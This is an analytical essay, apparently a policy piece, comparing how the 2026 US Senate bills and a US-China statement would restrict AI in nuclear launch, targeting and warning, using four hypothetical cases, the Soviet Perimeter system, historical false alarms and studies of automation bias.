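The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would keep AI and autonomous technology out of any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which is about as narrow as the Lima sentence. Senator Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would forbid the Defense Department to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Her office wrote in its summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, that the decision to launch "should remain solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". The bill's wording doesn't quite match that purpose, because executing a launch comes after deciding on one. Bloomberg Law blurred the same distinction when it described the committee's draft as essentially a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, which is closer to Slotkin's wording than to the committee's.

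Senator Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, repeats Slotkin's phrase about execution and adds a ban on AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". Her office called this an "absolute prohibition" in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). But another section lists the same two uses among those that need written approval from a senior Pentagon official before deployment, which makes little sense for uses the bill bans. The ban would presumably prevail.

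The 2023 bill also covered launching and targeting, but only by an autonomous weapons system. That condition leaves out more cases than its sponsors seem to have intended.

### Four cases

The table applies each wording to four imagined systems. "Barred" means that the text, if it were law, would forbid the system. For the Lima sentence, it means that the system would contradict what the two leaders affirmed.

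| | AI fires when sensors report an attack | AI gives the president a false warning | Officer approves an AI target list unread | AI relays or authenticates the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Barred, unless people preset the targets | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lima sentence | Barred, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Senate committee draft | Barred, with the same doubt | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
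| Slotkin bill | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Arguably barred |
| Gillibrand bill | Barred | Allowed, perhaps with senior approval | Probably barred | Arguably barred |

**A system that fires by itself.** The Soviet military built something close to this in Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which it designed to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would switch the system on by sending part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker. If the bunker's equipment then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would form a launch order and transmit it to special rockets, which would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order directly to the missiles,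 bypassing the local crews. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical steps and that the rest was "totally automated".

Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, described a larger role for people. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, he said the system was not fully automatic. He said it looked for seismic, radiation and pressure signs of a nuclear explosion and then tried to reach the leadership, but the duty officers in the bunker would make the final choice. RAND, an American research institute, describes Perimeter as allowing a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, which fits either account. Russia seems to have kept the system. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates an Interfax report that it has been updated.

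A government could argue that any of the five wordings allows a fully automatic Perimeter, although all of them seem to rule it out. Blair and Yarynich agree that people had to switch the system on, and a government could claim that those people made a conditional launch decision in advance when they did so. The Pentagon accepts similar reasoning for conventional weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not manual control, so a person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. If that reading were applied to a dead hand, the Lima sentence would restrict very little.

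The bans on "execution" avoid this problem, because the machine would carry out the launch no matter who had made the decision, but they have another. Slotkin and Gillibrand prohibit the use of "artificial intelligence", and lawyers could dispute whether a trigger that follows a few fixed rules, as 1980s electronics did, meets the legal definition. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the Coons–Reed bill on which the committee based its draft, is less open to that dispute because it prohibits the use of "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability".

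The oddest gap is in the 2023 bill, which might not ban a dead hand that launches a war plan written by people. Under the Pentagon's definitions, which Senator Gillibrand's office cites as the basis for her own in its *Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if software handles the "timing of when to fire". Such a dead hand could fit this description, and the ban covers only autonomous weapons systems. The sponsors defined meaningful human control to include control over the time of use, but that test applies only to systems that already count as autonomous. A judge would probably look for a way around this result, given the bill's title and purpose.

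Blair also describes an American counterpart that used people instead of machines. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. None of the five wordings would affect such an arrangement, because humans other than the president would remain in control.

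**A false warning.** Suppose an AI system reports an attack that is not happening, and the president orders retaliation minutes later. Every wording in the table allows this, because a person made the decision, chose the war plan and gave the order. The 2023 bill's definition does not cover warning software or any other decision support, however much the president relies on it, because such programs never engage a target.

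Something similar happened without AI in January 1995, when Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, the alert reached the briefcases that Boris Yeltsin and his two top military officials used for nuclear decisions, and Yeltsin began an emergency conference. It ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. RAND treats a false alarm from early warning and a false signal inside the Dead Hand as separate routes to accidental nuclear war, and a ban on automatic launch blocks only the second.

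Gillibrand's bill comes closest to regulating the warning system. The defense secretary could designate the system "high-consequence", and the department would then have to test it realistically, prepare fallback procedures and name an accountable human decision-maker. The secretary would probably have to choose to do this, because the bill does not mention early warning among the uses it designates automatically, which include nuclear targeting and launch, support for lethal targeting, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association welcomed making the Pentagon justify new AI tools in nuclear matters. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, doubted that requiring approval from an under secretary who favors AI would restrain anyone.

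**An unread target list.** An officer who approves a target list without reading it has only nominal control. The 2023 bill would allow this because an operator has intervened and the software fires nothing. Under Gillibrand's bill, whether this is allowed depends on the word "selection". Her bill elsewhere treats "target recommendation" for lethal operations as a separate use that senior officials can approve, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that the software recommended the targets and the officer selected them. That argument would be hard to maintain if the officer had not opened the file. The bill would also make it Pentagon policy that AI "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions on the use of force.

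The case is less far-fetched in conventional war. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) cites a report in The Economist that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate they admit is "beyond human scope". Nuclear planners usually have months to prepare their target lists, so they have less excuse for not reading them, though they would have less time if a plan were redrawn during a crisis. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the House Armed Services Committee has similar worries about AI-generated target lists and operational plans, and wants limits on autonomous weapons to extend to mission planning and target selection.

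**Relaying or authenticating the order.** Suppose the president orders a strike and AI routes the message or checks that it is genuine. The Lima sentence permits this because a person decided. Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bans on "execution" arguably forbid it, perhaps even for a tool that only looks for signs of tampering. The danger is that the software accepts a forged order and crews launch in good faith, although neither the president nor an AI decided to start a war. Section 1638 addresses this risk, but only as a statement of policy.

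### Is a human at the last step enough?

The argument that it is not enough goes roughly like this:

1. A president learns of an attack only through sensors, software and the people who interpret them.
2. If AI filters the data and ranks the options, it has shaped the decision before he sees anything.
3. He has minutes, so he cannot check the result for himself.
4. People in that position tend to accept what the machine tells them.
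5. So a human can make the final decision and still add very little judgment of his own.

The claim about information is hard to dispute. Machines have filtered warning data for decades, and their role is growing. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), director Daryl Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. Kimball warns that the speed AI makes possible could weaken oversight of both war plans and key decisions. The claim about time holds only if the president wants to fire before enemy warheads land.

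Some good experiments have tested the claim about deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed volunteers quick series of images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot then gave an opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

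Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the chatbot's advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

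Deference also varies with experience. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A president might likewise distrust an AI's advice or rely on it too much, depending on how much they know about AI.

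None of these researchers tested nuclear officers, who should be harder to mislead than the volunteers. Warning officers confer with one another, compare two kinds of sensor and train for false alarms, while the volunteers worked alone and risked nothing. But doctors eventually learn whether a diagnosis was right, whereas no officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack on the warning screens. The experiments make it likely that some deference would survive in a command center, but they don't show how much, so the 12-point drop among doctors can't be used as an estimate for STRATCOM.

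### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known example of a person overruling a machine is from September 26, 1983. Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control center, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did so because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

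Petrov relied on a sense of what a real attack would look like, which the software lacked. He did not personally prevent a launch, though people often say he did. He had no authority to order one, and his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and act on it. Another officer might have passed the alarm on, and Petrov later said he had been far from certain. One lucky case is poor evidence of how often people catch such errors.

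Petrov's job was to inform the launch decision, not to make it, and that is the important detail for rules on human control. A government could replace everyone in his position with software and still comply with the Lima sentence, the Senate committee's draft and both senators' bans. Only wording like the 2022 US policy's "informing" would protect that job, and only if officials counted his assessment as "critical".

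### In defense of a narrow rule

One argument for a narrow rule is that governments will agree to it. China endorsed human control over the decision after declining broader texts, and the Senate committee accepted a ban on AI decisions but not Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting. A narrow rule is also clear to officials, whereas a ban on AI in anything that informs the president would be hard to apply to systems that have used automation since the 1950s. These are persuasive reasons to adopt the narrow rule, but they do not show that it is enough.

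AI might also reduce false alarms. A program that compared several kinds of sensor could perhaps have recognized that sunlight caused the 1983 alarm. But engineers have no data from real nuclear attacks, so they must train such a program on simulations and missile tests. Fewer false alarms would also change how people respond to those that remain, because the president would have more reason to believe each warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and that the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about 1 in 100. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that chance rises to about 1 in 11, which means the warning is still probably wrong.

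People make mistakes too, as the 1979 training tape incident at NORAD showed, so the fair comparison is between officers with AI and officers without it. In the 1983 case the human did better than the machine, but in other cases a human might do worse. That possibility is a good reason not to ban AI from warning systems outright, but it also makes officers' ability to work without the software more important. The Senate committee's draft, in the text reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would require regular tests of operators' skill at identifying targets and assessing threats manually. If the Pentagon applied this requirement to warning crews, it would do more to reduce deference to the software than another sentence on who makes the final decision.

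### Could either side check?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can tell from outside whether an analyst or a program produced the assessment on the other's screens, and a software update could change the answer overnight. Inspectors would need access to each country's most secret systems, and what they learned could help an enemy disable those systems.

Perimeter shows that even a full test can reveal little to outside observers. On November 13, 1984, a Soviet missile relayed a launch order to a second missile, which launched 40 minutes after the first. US intelligence tracked both, but Blair writes that it looked like an unremarkable test. Years later, interviews with the people who had built and run the system gave a fuller picture.

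Compliance is easier to check at home than abroad. Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to keep logs and to notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a high-consequence type of AI, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. González reasonably asks what penalties would follow a violation, but American lawmakers would at least have records to examine. China has no comparable public oversight, and Beijing could not inspect the American records.

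Since neither side can verify the software, many experts prefer measures that make mistakes less dangerous. Blair proposed taking nuclear forces off alert, separating warheads from missiles and revoking any authority to launch without civilian leaders' permission. Outsiders might at least partly observe the removal of warheads, and it would give leaders time to discover that a warning was false, whether a person or a program had produced it. But such measures have to be large to work. Podvig (2006) argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that cutting each side's high-alert force to about 500 warheads would not reduce the danger, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

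Other proposals are more modest. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre suggested that governments exchange information on how they test military AI and agree on rules for incidents involving autonomous systems. Governments can also announce missile launches in advance, as Washington and Moscow agreed to do in 1988. This works only if the notice reaches the radar crews. Norway told Russia about its 1995 rocket launch in advance, but the crews never got the message.
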